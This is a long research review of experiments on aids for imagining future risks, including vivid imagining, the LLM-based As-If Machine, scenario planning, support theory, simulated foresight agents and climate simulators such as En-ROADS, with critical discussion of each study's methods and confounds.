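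Again, imagining made no detectable difference to perceived risk. The students who imagined specific events rated the personal risk of climate change at 6.46 out of 7, and the others rated it at 6.56. They also stated how much of their 50-kroner payment they would donate to an environmental organisation. The first group offered 13.89 kroner on average and the second offered 19.88. This difference was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted and fell just short of statistical significance. When they excluded extreme answers, the second group's average fell to 8.71 and the difference reversed. They had committed in advance to keeping those answers, so they concluded that imagining had no effect on donations.

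The two experiments agree with each other, but they conflict with a 2018 experiment by Pei-Shan Lee and colleagues. In that study, people who imagined future environmental problems behaved in more environmentally friendly ways, and the statistical analysis linked this to a higher perceived risk. Bø and Wolff offer several explanations:

- **The questions differed.** Lee and colleagues measured how *probable* people thought the problems were, while Bø and Wolff asked how *risky* they were. People often judge risk mainly by how bad an outcome would be. The climate questions even took the event as given ("How risky is it if you experience more floods"), so the answers would probably have missed a change in judged probability.
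- **The exercise may have been too weak.** In the climate experiment, specific imagining made thoughts only 0.35 SD more vivid, and did not make the events feel closer.
- **The samples may have been too small.** Bø and Wolff planned both experiments to detect effects of about 0.5 SD. They doubt that a smaller effect explains the results, but they accept that earlier studies may have exaggerated its size.

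The psychology students were also probably more worried about the climate than most people, and their average ratings, near 6.5 out of 7, left little room for an increase. The idea that imagining helps only with unfamiliar dangers remains largely untested. Bø and Wolff had expected floods to be harder to picture than extreme temperatures, but the students found them equally easy.

### The As-If Machine

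Both of Bø and Wolff's experiments gave everyone in a group the same scenes to imagine. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that adapts the scene to each person's life and helps her write it. The participant first fills in a form about her circumstances. Four AI components, which all use the same language model, then do different jobs:

- The **Initializer** writes how the event might begin for her, and she sees this as the opening of her story.
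- The **Predictor** works out how the event would affect her.
- The **Storyteller** combines the opening and the effects into a plot, which she does not see.
- The **Autocompleter** offers a short continuation whenever she pauses while writing. She can accept it or keep typing.

Early testers objected when suggested text described their feelings, so the designers instructed the Autocompleter to leave out the writer's thoughts and emotions. Participants wrote most of the passages about thoughts and emotions themselves, and the suggestions tended to supply physical detail and the structure of the scenario. Participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, or about 17%.

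The researchers ran two randomised trials. The first had 1,007 participants and concerned US science funding. The treatment group used the system to write for about six minutes about a 14-month wait for a specialist appointment, caused by cuts to grants that train specialists. The second trial had 894 participants, and its treatment group wrote for seven minutes about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each trial also had two comparison groups: one read an expert-written story on the same topic, and the other used the same system to write an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

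Afterwards, participants rated how relevant the issue felt to their own lives and how easily they could imagine its effects on them. They also answered questions about their policy attitudes. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, between the As-If Machine group and each comparison group.

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
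| Closeness, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness increased by almost the same amount in both trials, but the gains in policy support differed. An effect of 0.54 SD moves someone at the median to about the 71st percentile, and one of 0.16 SD to about the 56th.

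Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions about science funding than about satellite cybersecurity. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. In the science trial, the effect on attitudes also appeared only among people who knew little about the topic. This explanation is plausible, but the trials did not vary how firm people's opinions were. The trials also measured attitudes differently. The science trial used two questions, about the personal benefits of US science and the share of federal spending that should go to health research. The satellite trial used seven, including some about spending priorities and about opposing politicians who wanted cuts.

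The trials show that the As-If Machine as a whole made distant risks feel closer, but they do not show which part of it was responsible. It differed from the expert-written story in its personal details, interactive format and plot. In the science trial, the expert-written story was about a girl whom doctors had cured of cancer, while the As-If Machine group wrote about going without care. Some of the effect in the satellite trial may also have come from learning facts that a list could have taught. Many participants reported discovering that everyday services they used, such as card payments, depended on satellites.

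Personal detail had drawbacks too. Some participants did not believe in a 14-month wait, and others found the satellite attack exaggerated. A few became so absorbed in their own predicament that they thought less about the policy. One received a suggestion about phoning an aunt who had died. The trials measured all outcomes by asking participants questions immediately after the exercise, so they can't show whether the effects lasted or led to action.

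### Did closeness change the attitudes?

Ashkinaze and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the As-If Machine's effect on attitudes passes through a proposed intermediate step, feeling closer to the issue. In the satellite trial, the system raised closeness by 0.38 SD compared with the expert-written story. People who felt 1 SD closer to the issue scored about 0.62 SD higher on support. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 SD, the part of the effect on support that the analysis attributes to closeness.

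Only the first of those links comes from random assignment. The researchers assigned people to a writing task, not to a level of closeness, so the link between closeness and attitudes is a correlation. Someone who already worried about infrastructure might both feel closer to the issue and want more spending on it. Deciding that a policy matters could also lead people to say that the issue feels relevant to them. Participants answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, so it is unknown whether closeness or attitudes came first. One of the satellite attitude questions also asked about personal importance, which overlaps with closeness.

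The science trial gives another reason for caution. In its analysis, closeness accounts for a 0.33 SD gain in attitudes compared with unrelated writing, but the total gain was only 0.10 SD. If both figures are right, the system must have reduced support by about 0.23 SD in some other way, perhaps because absorption in a personal story distracted people from the policy. But the 0.33 SD figure may reflect a correlation rather than an effect of closeness.

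Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden common cause of closeness and attitudes would have to be to explain away their results. It would have to produce a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes of about 0.40 in the science trial and 0.56 to 0.62 in the satellite trial, so a weak common cause would not be enough. The calculation does not rule out that attitudes influenced closeness, however, and the researchers describe their results only as consistent with an effect through closeness.

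### Imagining an event can make it seem more likely

The main objection to these aids is that imagining an event can raise its judged probability without giving the person any new evidence. In a study reported in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Both groups had the same public evidence about the election, so if imagining pulled their estimates in opposite directions, it can't have made both more accurate.

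Explaining how an event might come about has a similar effect. In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler argued that people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily treat it as true, interpret the evidence in that light, and look for reasons that support it. He argued that they then find it hard to return to a neutral view when they estimate its probability. Reading a scenario involves much the same process.

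Trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with only reading about the disease, imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think they were less likely to. They seem to have judged the probability partly by how easily they could picture the symptoms.

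Before their climate experiment, Bø and Wolff surveyed tourists in Bergen and found that people who could more easily imagine the consequences of events such as floods also rated those events as more likely (a correlation of 0.44). The survey can't establish which came first, since people may have thought more about events they already expected. Repetition may also matter. In research that Bø and Wolff cite, people who repeatedly imagined a future event came to consider it more plausible, while those who repeatedly imagined an alternative to a past event came to consider that alternative less plausible.

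The effect does not always appear. In the terrorism experiment, vivid imagining did not raise perceived risk, although participants were asked about risk, not strictly probability. The As-If Machine trials measured closeness and policy attitudes but not how likely people thought a satellite attack was. Part of the rise in support could have come from people thinking an attack was more likely, although the exercise gave them no good reason to think so.

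An increase in judged probability can be justified. Someone who imagines a day without satellites may notice a real weakness she had overlooked. But she usually learns more about how much damage an attack would do than about how likely it is. She could use the exercise to decide what to protect, and estimate the probability separately from past attacks and what is known about potential attackers. Otherwise her estimate may depend on which story she happened to write. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make an invented danger feel personally relevant as easily as a real one.

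The results for hard-to-picture symptoms are especially worrying for unprecedented risks. An official who tries to imagine an AI system attacking the power grid, and can't think how it would start, may conclude that it won't happen. An aid could help by supplying the opening, as the As-If Machine does. Its early testers also struggled to begin when they had only an abstract scenario. But a well-written opening can push the official's estimate too high, and she may have no way to tell when the two errors cancel out.

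### Speaking for future generations

Some experiments ask people to take the side of those who will live with a decision, rather than imagine an event in their own lives. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues published the best-known one in 2017. Participants in Japan played in groups of three, with each group representing a generation. The first group could share about 36 dollars or about 27. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by about 9 dollars for the next group, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged.

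In some groups, one of the three members had the job of speaking for later generations. Of these groups, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of groups without such a spokesperson. Choosing it cost participants real money.

Imagination may not have produced this effect. The spokesperson was instructed to speak for later groups, which comes close to being told which option to support. With that player already in favor, only one more member had to agree to form a majority. The experiment is therefore better evidence that representation can change a group's decision than that picturing future people makes anyone care more about them. The harm to the next group was also certain and easy to calculate, which is rarely true of a long-term risk.

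Later studies suggest that how often groups choose the sustainable option depends on who is playing. When Moinul Shahrier, Koji Kotani and Tatsuyoshi Saijo ran this kind of game in Bangladesh, rural groups chose it much more often than urban ones. So the 28% in the Japanese experiment is not a general estimate of how often people protect later generations without a spokesperson.

Researchers have also tried the idea in local government. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined they were already living there in 2060. The first group concentrated more on existing problems, and the second was more willing to propose ambitious long-term measures. Unlike the players in the laboratory, however, the residents did not have to pay for what they proposed.

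## Experiments on considering several possible futures

Vividly imagining one event can make it seem more likely than it is, so planners often ask people to consider several futures side by side. This can fail if people do not consider a wider range of futures than before, or if they do but their judgments do not improve.

### How scenario planning works

Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenario planning in the 1950s for policies whose effects would last decades, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues recount in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took it up in the late 1960s, and other companies noticed when Shell coped well with the 1973 oil crisis. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it.

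Planners start with a decision and a time horizon, such as which ports to expand over the next 30 years. They then choose how the scenarios will differ. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn et al., 2019) describes three common approaches. Scenarios can differ in how favorable they are, in whether some event happens (such as a new government taking office), or in the level of some quantity (such as the share of cars that drive themselves). A widely used technique combines two uncertain factors to get four scenarios. For AI, the factors might be technical progress (fast or slow) and regulation (strict or loose).

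Planners usually stop at three to five scenarios, because more would be confusing. Wheatcroft and colleagues recommend that each one be plausible, relevant, clearly different from the others and challenging to conventional views. The parts of each scenario should also fit together. If a scenario puts an environmentally minded party in power, for example, it should probably include both higher taxes on emissions and larger subsidies for renewable energy. The planners then check how each option would fare in each scenario, looking for options that do well in most and badly in none.

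### Effects on confidence

One argument for scenario planning is that it reduces overconfidence. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, they tend to be wrong much more than 10% of the time because the ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios widen these ranges. Business students forecast quantities such as profit margin and market share, and gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios can offset people's excessive confidence in the future they expected by using another bias, the conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed stories seem more probable than they are.

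The study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they were answering a second time. A 1996 experiment by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek had one and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast social trends, such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago, over five decades. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than the control group.

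Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because the business students knew more about what they were forecasting. If familiarity is the reason, the 1996 result is more relevant to long-term risk, since nobody is familiar with the technology of 2075. Neither result shows whether people's confidence became a better match for their accuracy.

### A test with transport planners

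Phadnis and colleagues tested scenario planning on people who advise on real decisions. They ran three one-day workshops for US transport agencies planning for the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners. In two of the workshops, participants said whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments and how sure they were. They answered before the workshop, after a session on one scenario, and after discussing all the scenarios.

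Considering several scenarios in a workshop at an ocean port left average confidence almost unchanged, at 81.1% before and 81.4% after. However, about 70% of individual judgements changed, either in the recommendation or in how confident the person was.

The session on a single scenario had a more consistent effect. Of the judgements that changed, 63% became more favorable when the participant's group considered the investment useful in its scenario, and 69% became less favorable when the group considered it wasteful. People who had been certain at the start changed their answers about half as often as the rest. These results suggest that people who study one scenario come to favor whatever would be useful in it, which could also happen in a tabletop exercise. But the same people judged the investments and voted on which were useful, so some agreement between the two was likely.

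The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that kind of infrastructure. The share of answers favoring specific projects fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards.

This is a sensible response to an uncertain future, but the evidence that scenarios caused it is weak. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted to use every expert's advice. The questionnaire also identified which strategies were more flexible, so participants could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, although their answers were anonymous. The statistical test treated all 351 answers as independent, even though only 27 people gave them.

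### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected political and economic forecasts from experts over about two decades. He found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were generally more accurate than "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

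That openness became a weakness when Tetlock asked experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan, reports that the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but that the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards. Their forecasts became less accurate because they had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors, perhaps because they knew enough to think of a plausible route to almost any outcome.

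The exercises covered only two countries, and Canada did not break up. If Tetlock had asked about the Soviet Union in the mid-1980s, imagining a collapse might have corrected forecasts that gave it too low a probability. But when only one of several outcomes can happen, raising the probability of all of them will usually make forecasts less accurate overall.

Training can include a safeguard against this error. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes short courses that taught participants in a later forecasting project either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course covered best and worst cases and taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. He considers the training a rare success at helping people overcome their biases, but he judges the two courses together, so the contribution of the scenarios is unclear.

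### Support theory

In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for totals above 100%, which they called support theory. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

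*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

where *s* is support. A description that spells out the possibilities usually brings more evidence to mind than one that lumps them together. "Canada breaks up" therefore has less support than a list of specific ways in which it could break up, even if both cover the same events.

Suppose that exactly one of four equally likely outcomes must happen, and that each has a support of 4 when a person thinks about it specifically. To judge one outcome, she compares it with "anything else". This covers the other three outcomes, so its support should be 12, but it gets only 6 because it is vague. She gives the outcome a probability of 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. If she does the same for the other three, her total is 160%.

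In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar total among doctors. Each doctor read about a hospital patient and estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. One of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

Spelling out possibilities can also lower the estimate. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people thought death from disease was less likely when the question listed atypical examples, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis. Such examples may lower estimates in the same way as the hard-to-picture symptoms in the 1985 disease experiment.

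### Rescaling to 100%

The simplest way to correct a total above 100% is to divide each estimate by the total. In the invented example below, an official estimates the worst attack AI systems will carry out on the power grid within ten years. She then writes a scenario for each possibility and estimates again.

| Worst attack within ten years | First estimate | After writing scenarios | Rescaled |
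|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70% | 64% | 40% |
| Attack without a blackout | 20% | 48% | 30% |
| Blackout of up to a day | 7% | 32% | 20% |
| Longer blackout | 3% | 16% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 160% | 100% |

Dividing by 1.6 makes the estimates consistent but does not restore the original ones. The chance of a blackout is now 30% instead of 10%, although the official has learned nothing about the grid or its attackers. Rescaling reduces every estimate by the same proportion, so it undoes the error only if the exercise inflated them all equally. That is unlikely, because it is easier to write a compelling story about an attack than about ten years without one.

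Rescaling also assumes that the list is complete. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that scenarios covering every possible outcome are often difficult to design, and that probabilities are ill-defined if the scenarios leave any out. Adding "something else" to the list helps, but people tend to underestimate the probability of whatever a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers left out several major causes, the average estimate for "all other problems" rose from 8% to only 14%, when it should have risen to about 47%.

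The official could avoid some of these problems by estimating the chance of any attack before she writes the scenarios. She could then divide that figure among the different kinds of attack.

### Simulated agents and the Futures Wheel

In scenario planning, people have to think of the possibilities themselves. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method from the early 1970s, to test whether language models could find consequences that people miss. Participants write a development in the middle of a page, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same question about each answer. For example, if an AI system imitates a dead relative, families might talk to it every day. This could lead to lawsuits over its misuse, and eventually to overloaded courts.

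The researchers simulated six participants with one language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and gave each a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were harmful. The simulated participants considered four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, an imitation of a dead relative (a "griefbot") and an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. The researchers ran the process 30 times for each use. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. After the software kept only the risks and removed duplicates, 27 to 47 remained.

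For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise themselves. In each group, 18 people could ask an AI for suggestions. A panel of 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing whether people or agents had produced them. Among other things, the panel judged whether each risk was systemic, meaning it could have wide effects on society.

Without AI help, experts identified 7 to 17 distinct risks per use, and laypeople 14 to 20. With help, experts identified 23 to 32, nearly as many as the agents. But the panel considered 93% of the agents' risks systemic, compared with 43% to 63% of those from people with AI help. For people without help, the share ranged from 12% to 43%, except in one group, where it was 100%. The agents' risks also covered more subjects, while people concentrated on social and legal harms.

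Part of this gap may come from wording. The agents' instructions defined a systemic consequence, and phrases such as "worldwide" and "at scale" recur in their answers. Seven senior specialists who reviewed risks from both sources considered about 75% of the agents' risks systemic. They rejected some, such as data breaches, because these risks apply to any AI system. One specialist doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

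The agents also had blind spots. They produced few technical risks and no environmental ones, and the researchers found almost no environmental consequences when they tried two other models. The specialists added 19 risks, many of which came from thinking about particular people and places:

- A child might tell the toy that someone is hurting her, and the information might never reach the school or the police.
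- Children might grieve when a company discontinues the toy, and discarded toys would add to electronic waste.
- The assisted dying app might create a grey market in drugs, or local governments might use it to put pressure on vulnerable people.

The agents widened the range of risks considered, and several specialists said that starting from a list was easier than starting from a blank page. The study does not show that a longer list improves judgement. The panel rated the agents' risks as less likely and less severe than those listed by people, though different experts rated the two sets. Nobody knows yet which of the risks will happen. A long list of dangers could also lead to the error that Tetlock found, in which describing a danger in detail makes it seem more likely.

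### Faith in AI predictions

AI could also narrow the futures people consider, if they treat its predictions as settled. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,305 participants, that tested a version of this idea. The main task was a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. Participants could take either box B alone or both boxes. Box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. Because the system had already made its prediction, taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking box B alone.

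In the largest experiment, 42% to 45% of participants gave up the extra dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box. The "AI" in these experiments did not predict anything. In one experiment, its supposed prediction was "both boxes" in all five rounds, so anyone who took only box B got nothing. In the last round, 31% of participants still took only box B.

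Naito and Shirado interpret this behavior as a sign that people narrow the set of futures they consider. The prediction and the choice can combine in four ways, but people who take only box B seem to consider just the two in which the prediction is correct. But Naito and Shirado inferred this from participants' choices and did not ask them to list the outcomes they had considered.

Belief in the AI's accuracy does not fully explain the choices either. On average, participants thought it would be right about 62% of the time, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and thinks the AI is right with probability *q*, expects 3*q* dollars from box B alone and 4 − 3*q* from both boxes. Taking one box is therefore better only if *q* is above two-thirds. At 62%, she would expect 1.86 dollars from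 one box and 2.14 from both.

The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In another experiment, participants read about hypothetical situations, such as one in which a company decides whether to offer someone a job by predicting whether she will pursue interviews elsewhere. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 37% of cases when a human expert made the prediction, 27% when an AI did and 11% when there was no prediction.

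Choosing between boxes is very different from making a decision about long-term risk. The prediction concerned the participant's own behavior within minutes, she could win at most 4 dollars, and she did not have to imagine or compare distant events. A forecast that AI systems have a 5% chance of attacking the power grid within ten years is about the outside world, and an official can change the outcome by acting on the forecast. The official might still treat the forecast as settled and stop planning for anything else, but these experiments did not test that.

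## Studies of interactive simulators

Unlike a fixed forecast, a simulator lets people change the assumptions and get a new projection. Some simulators show random outcomes one after another to give people a sense of a probability. Others project the effects of a policy over several decades. Researchers have run controlled experiments on simulators of random outcomes, but have mostly studied policy simulators by surveying people before and after a session.

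### Using En-ROADS

En-ROADS is a free online climate model from the nonprofit Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan School of Management. Nearly 500,000 people have used it or its sister model, C-ROADS, according to the MIT Sloan press release *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026). Users see graphs of the world's energy sources and temperature up to 2100, and can change inputs such as carbon prices, building efficiency or population growth.

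In the version of the climate simulator that *The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020) describes, the world warms by 4.2°C by 2100 if the user changes nothing. A user might first try a breakthrough in clean energy and find that it reduces warming less than expected, because new power stations take years to build, existing coal plants usually keep running until they wear out, and cheaper energy makes people use more of it. The user can then add a carbon price or close coal plants early and compare the results, which the model recalculates in less than a tenth of a second.

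En-ROADS builds on an equation called the Kaya identity:

CO₂ emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

Suppose population grows by 1% a year and GDP per person by 2%, while energy per unit of GDP falls by 1.5% and CO₂ per unit of energy by 0.5%. Emissions then grow by just under 1% a year and double in about 72 years. If energy per unit of GDP falls by 2.5% a year instead, emissions stay almost flat. Few people could work this out in their heads, and En-ROADS also models construction delays, other greenhouse gases and the climate's response.

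### Drawing outcomes one by one

A simulator can also let people learn a probability from experience instead of calculating it. Most people are surprised that in a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over 50%. Someone who doesn't know the formula could have a computer generate many random groups of 23 and count how many contain a shared birthday.

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, examined when this kind of experience produces more accurate judgements than a description. *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, a working paper on the research, describes two experiments. In the first, people with different levels of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, with and without simulated outcomes. In the second, people made investment decisions using the results of a statistical analysis. Even people without statistical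 training made accurate judgements after seeing simulated outcomes, and many preferred simulated outcomes to a description.

*Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015) tested whether drawing outcomes also changes what people choose. Students in Zurich were given 20 Swiss francs (about $25) to invest in one of five products. The safest guaranteed a return of 3.6%, and the riskiest followed a stock index with no protection against losses. The students first read a description of the index's yearly returns and chose a product. They then drew 30 random returns for the index and 20 for each product, and chose again. The researchers paid them according to one of the two choices, picked at random.

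The students also estimated the chances of various returns, once after reading the description and once after the 30 index draws. The table shows the median estimates of the 105 students in the main experiment.

| Return over one year | Actual chance | Estimate after description | Estimate after draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
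| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

Most estimates moved toward the truth, but the median estimate for the largest losses moved away from it. The average error for that question still fell, from 8.6 to 6.0 percentage points, so the draws probably corrected some very high guesses while leading other students to guess too low. With 30 draws, about one student in five would see at most one loss of more than 20%.

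After the draws, 35.2% of the students switched to a riskier product and 16.2% to a safer one. Bradbury and colleagues ran six further experiments to test other explanations. When they removed instructions that hinted at the purpose of the draws, 38.1% took more risk and 7.9% took less. When another group drew returns first and read the description afterwards, 18.8% took more risk and 25.0% took less, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the shift toward risk was not just a result of choosing twice. The shift also persisted when the description included a detailed bar chart of the returns.

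It is harder to say whether the riskier choices were better. The students had overestimated the chance of a loss, so they had good reason to take more risk once they corrected that estimate. They were also about as satisfied with their results as before. But a person's satisfaction depends partly on luck, and the right amount of risk depends on how much they mind losing money.

Later results are less encouraging. Other researchers ran four online experiments with 3,804 participants in total, who divided money between a stock and a safe deposit over 20 rounds. In the first experiment, people who had used a simulator that drew outcomes and plotted them on a chart put 53% of their money into the stock, compared with 51% for people who had read a description. The simulator users did not feel better informed either. The findings may differ partly because these participants made repeated decisions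 and saw the results, while the Zurich students made a single choice before and after the draws.

In the second online experiment, the stock had a 2% chance in each round of losing about 70% of its value, which made the deposit the better investment on average. People who had used the simulator put 56% into the stock, while those who had read the description put in 47%. This result suggests that simulated experience may fail to convey the risk of a catastrophe. If an event has a 2% chance, about two-thirds of people who draw 20 outcomes will never see it. A designer can require more draws, as Bradbury and colleagues did, but most people who draw even 130 outcomes would never see an event with a chance of one in a thousand.

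In *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017) conclude that simulations seem to change how people perceive risk in the short term but not how they invest over longer periods.

### World Climate

World Climate is a negotiation game that uses C-ROADS. Players join one of six delegations, such as China or the European Union, and decide when their emissions will peak, how fast they will then fall and how much forest to protect. A facilitator enters the pledges into the model and shows everyone the projected warming, and the players negotiate again.

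Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) report in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* that, in their experience, the first round of pledges always falls short of the goal of limiting warming to 2°C. Many players also make the accumulation error described earlier, and the facilitator often corrects it with the bathtub comparison.

The researchers surveyed participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% had not played before and completed enough of both surveys to be included. The table gives their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gains in standard deviations.

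| Outcome | Before | After | Gain (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of its impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding of how CO₂ accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Urgency (such as worry, fear and anger) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intent to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

When asked directly, 81% of respondents said the session had made them more motivated to address climate change (40% a lot and 41% a little). Another 14% said their motivation had stayed high. The 81% looks far more impressive than the four-point rise in intent in the same survey, but the direct question relies on people to judge their own change, and they can easily give a polite answer.

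Participants who came to feel more urgency or hope also tended to report a larger rise in their intent to act. Gains in knowledge had no detectable association with intent once the analysis controlled for urgency and hope. Rooney-Varga and colleagues see this as evidence against the "information deficit" model, the idea that people will act once they know the facts.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the link between urgency and intent is only a correlation, like the link between closeness and attitudes in the As-If Machine trials. Participants rated their own urgency and intent, so someone who left in an enthusiastic mood might give higher answers to both, but her mood would do less to improve her answers to factual questions. People who learned more about the impacts of climate change also tended to feel more urgency, so knowledge could still affect intent indirectly.

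The study also reports much larger gains among people who started with low scores. Intent rose by 0.85 SD in the third of participants with the lowest initial intent and fell slightly in the highest third. The researchers attribute this difference to people near the top of the scale having little room to rise. But some of the pattern would appear even if the game had no effect, because people who score unusually low or high on one survey do so partly by chance and tend to score closer to average on the next. A comparison group would show how much of the gain came from this.

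A comparison by political attitude avoids most of this problem, because the researchers did not group participants by initial score. US participants who opposed government regulation of the market began with less knowledge and less urgency than those who favored it, but their gains were at least as large.

### En-ROADS with decision-makers

Most World Climate sessions took place in schools and universities. *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) studied people with more influence over policy. Across 37 sessions, 949 decision-makers, including state representatives, foreign service officers and executives, suggested climate policies and saw the model's projections.

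Participants learned about climate solutions, felt more personally connected to climate change and felt more able to act on it. MIT Sloan reports that they also became better at recognising popular measures that have little effect, such as planting trees and funding research on nuclear fusion. They better understood the effects of carbon pricing and more efficient buildings. The right answers to such questions depend on energy and climate models, so participants learned what the models project. Whether that matches what would happen in the world depends on how good the models are.

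Only about 32% of the 949 participants (roughly 300 people) completed both surveys. If they gained 0.3 SD on some measure and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain across all participants would be about 0.1 SD. The true average could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how the people who skipped a survey reacted.

In interviews after the sessions, many participants said they had acted or planned to act, for example by cutting their own emissions or supporting carbon pricing inside their companies. The interviews can't show how many would have done the same without En-ROADS.

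### Other explanations for the gains

Self-selection probably does not explain the World Climate results. People who choose to attend a climate workshop may be unusually ready to be persuaded, but about 44% of participants had to attend as part of a course or program unrelated to climate change, and they gained about as much as those who chose to come.

The effect of who completed the surveys is harder to dismiss. Gains were similar in World Climate sessions with high and low response rates, which is reassuring. But people who completed both surveys had been more willing to act at the start than people who completed only the first, and the researchers could not measure how the session changed those who did not answer afterwards.

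Demand effects could account for some of the changes in feelings and intentions. In the Climate Action Simulation, a role-play that uses En-ROADS, the facilitator presents the consequences of continued emissions and urges players to create a better outcome. The organisers suggest giving sweets to the fossil fuel delegation, to symbolise wealth and power, and paper and markers for protest signs to the "Climate Hawks". Players could easily guess which answers the organisers want. In the meta-analysis described earlier, deliberate hints shifted answers by 0.21 SD on average, about the same as the gain in hope from World Climate and more than half the gain in urgency.

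The share of participants who answered the accumulation question correctly rose from 33% to 50%. A wish to please is a poor explanation for this improvement, because the correct answer is not the one most people expect. The improvement is the best evidence that people learned something from World Climate, although they may have learned as much from the facilitator's explanation as from the model.

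The facilitator's skill seems to matter less than one might expect. In the World Climate study, participants gained more hope when members of the research team ran the session than when self-taught facilitators did, but the other outcomes did not differ consistently. All the facilitators used the same slides, however, so the gains could come from the talk.

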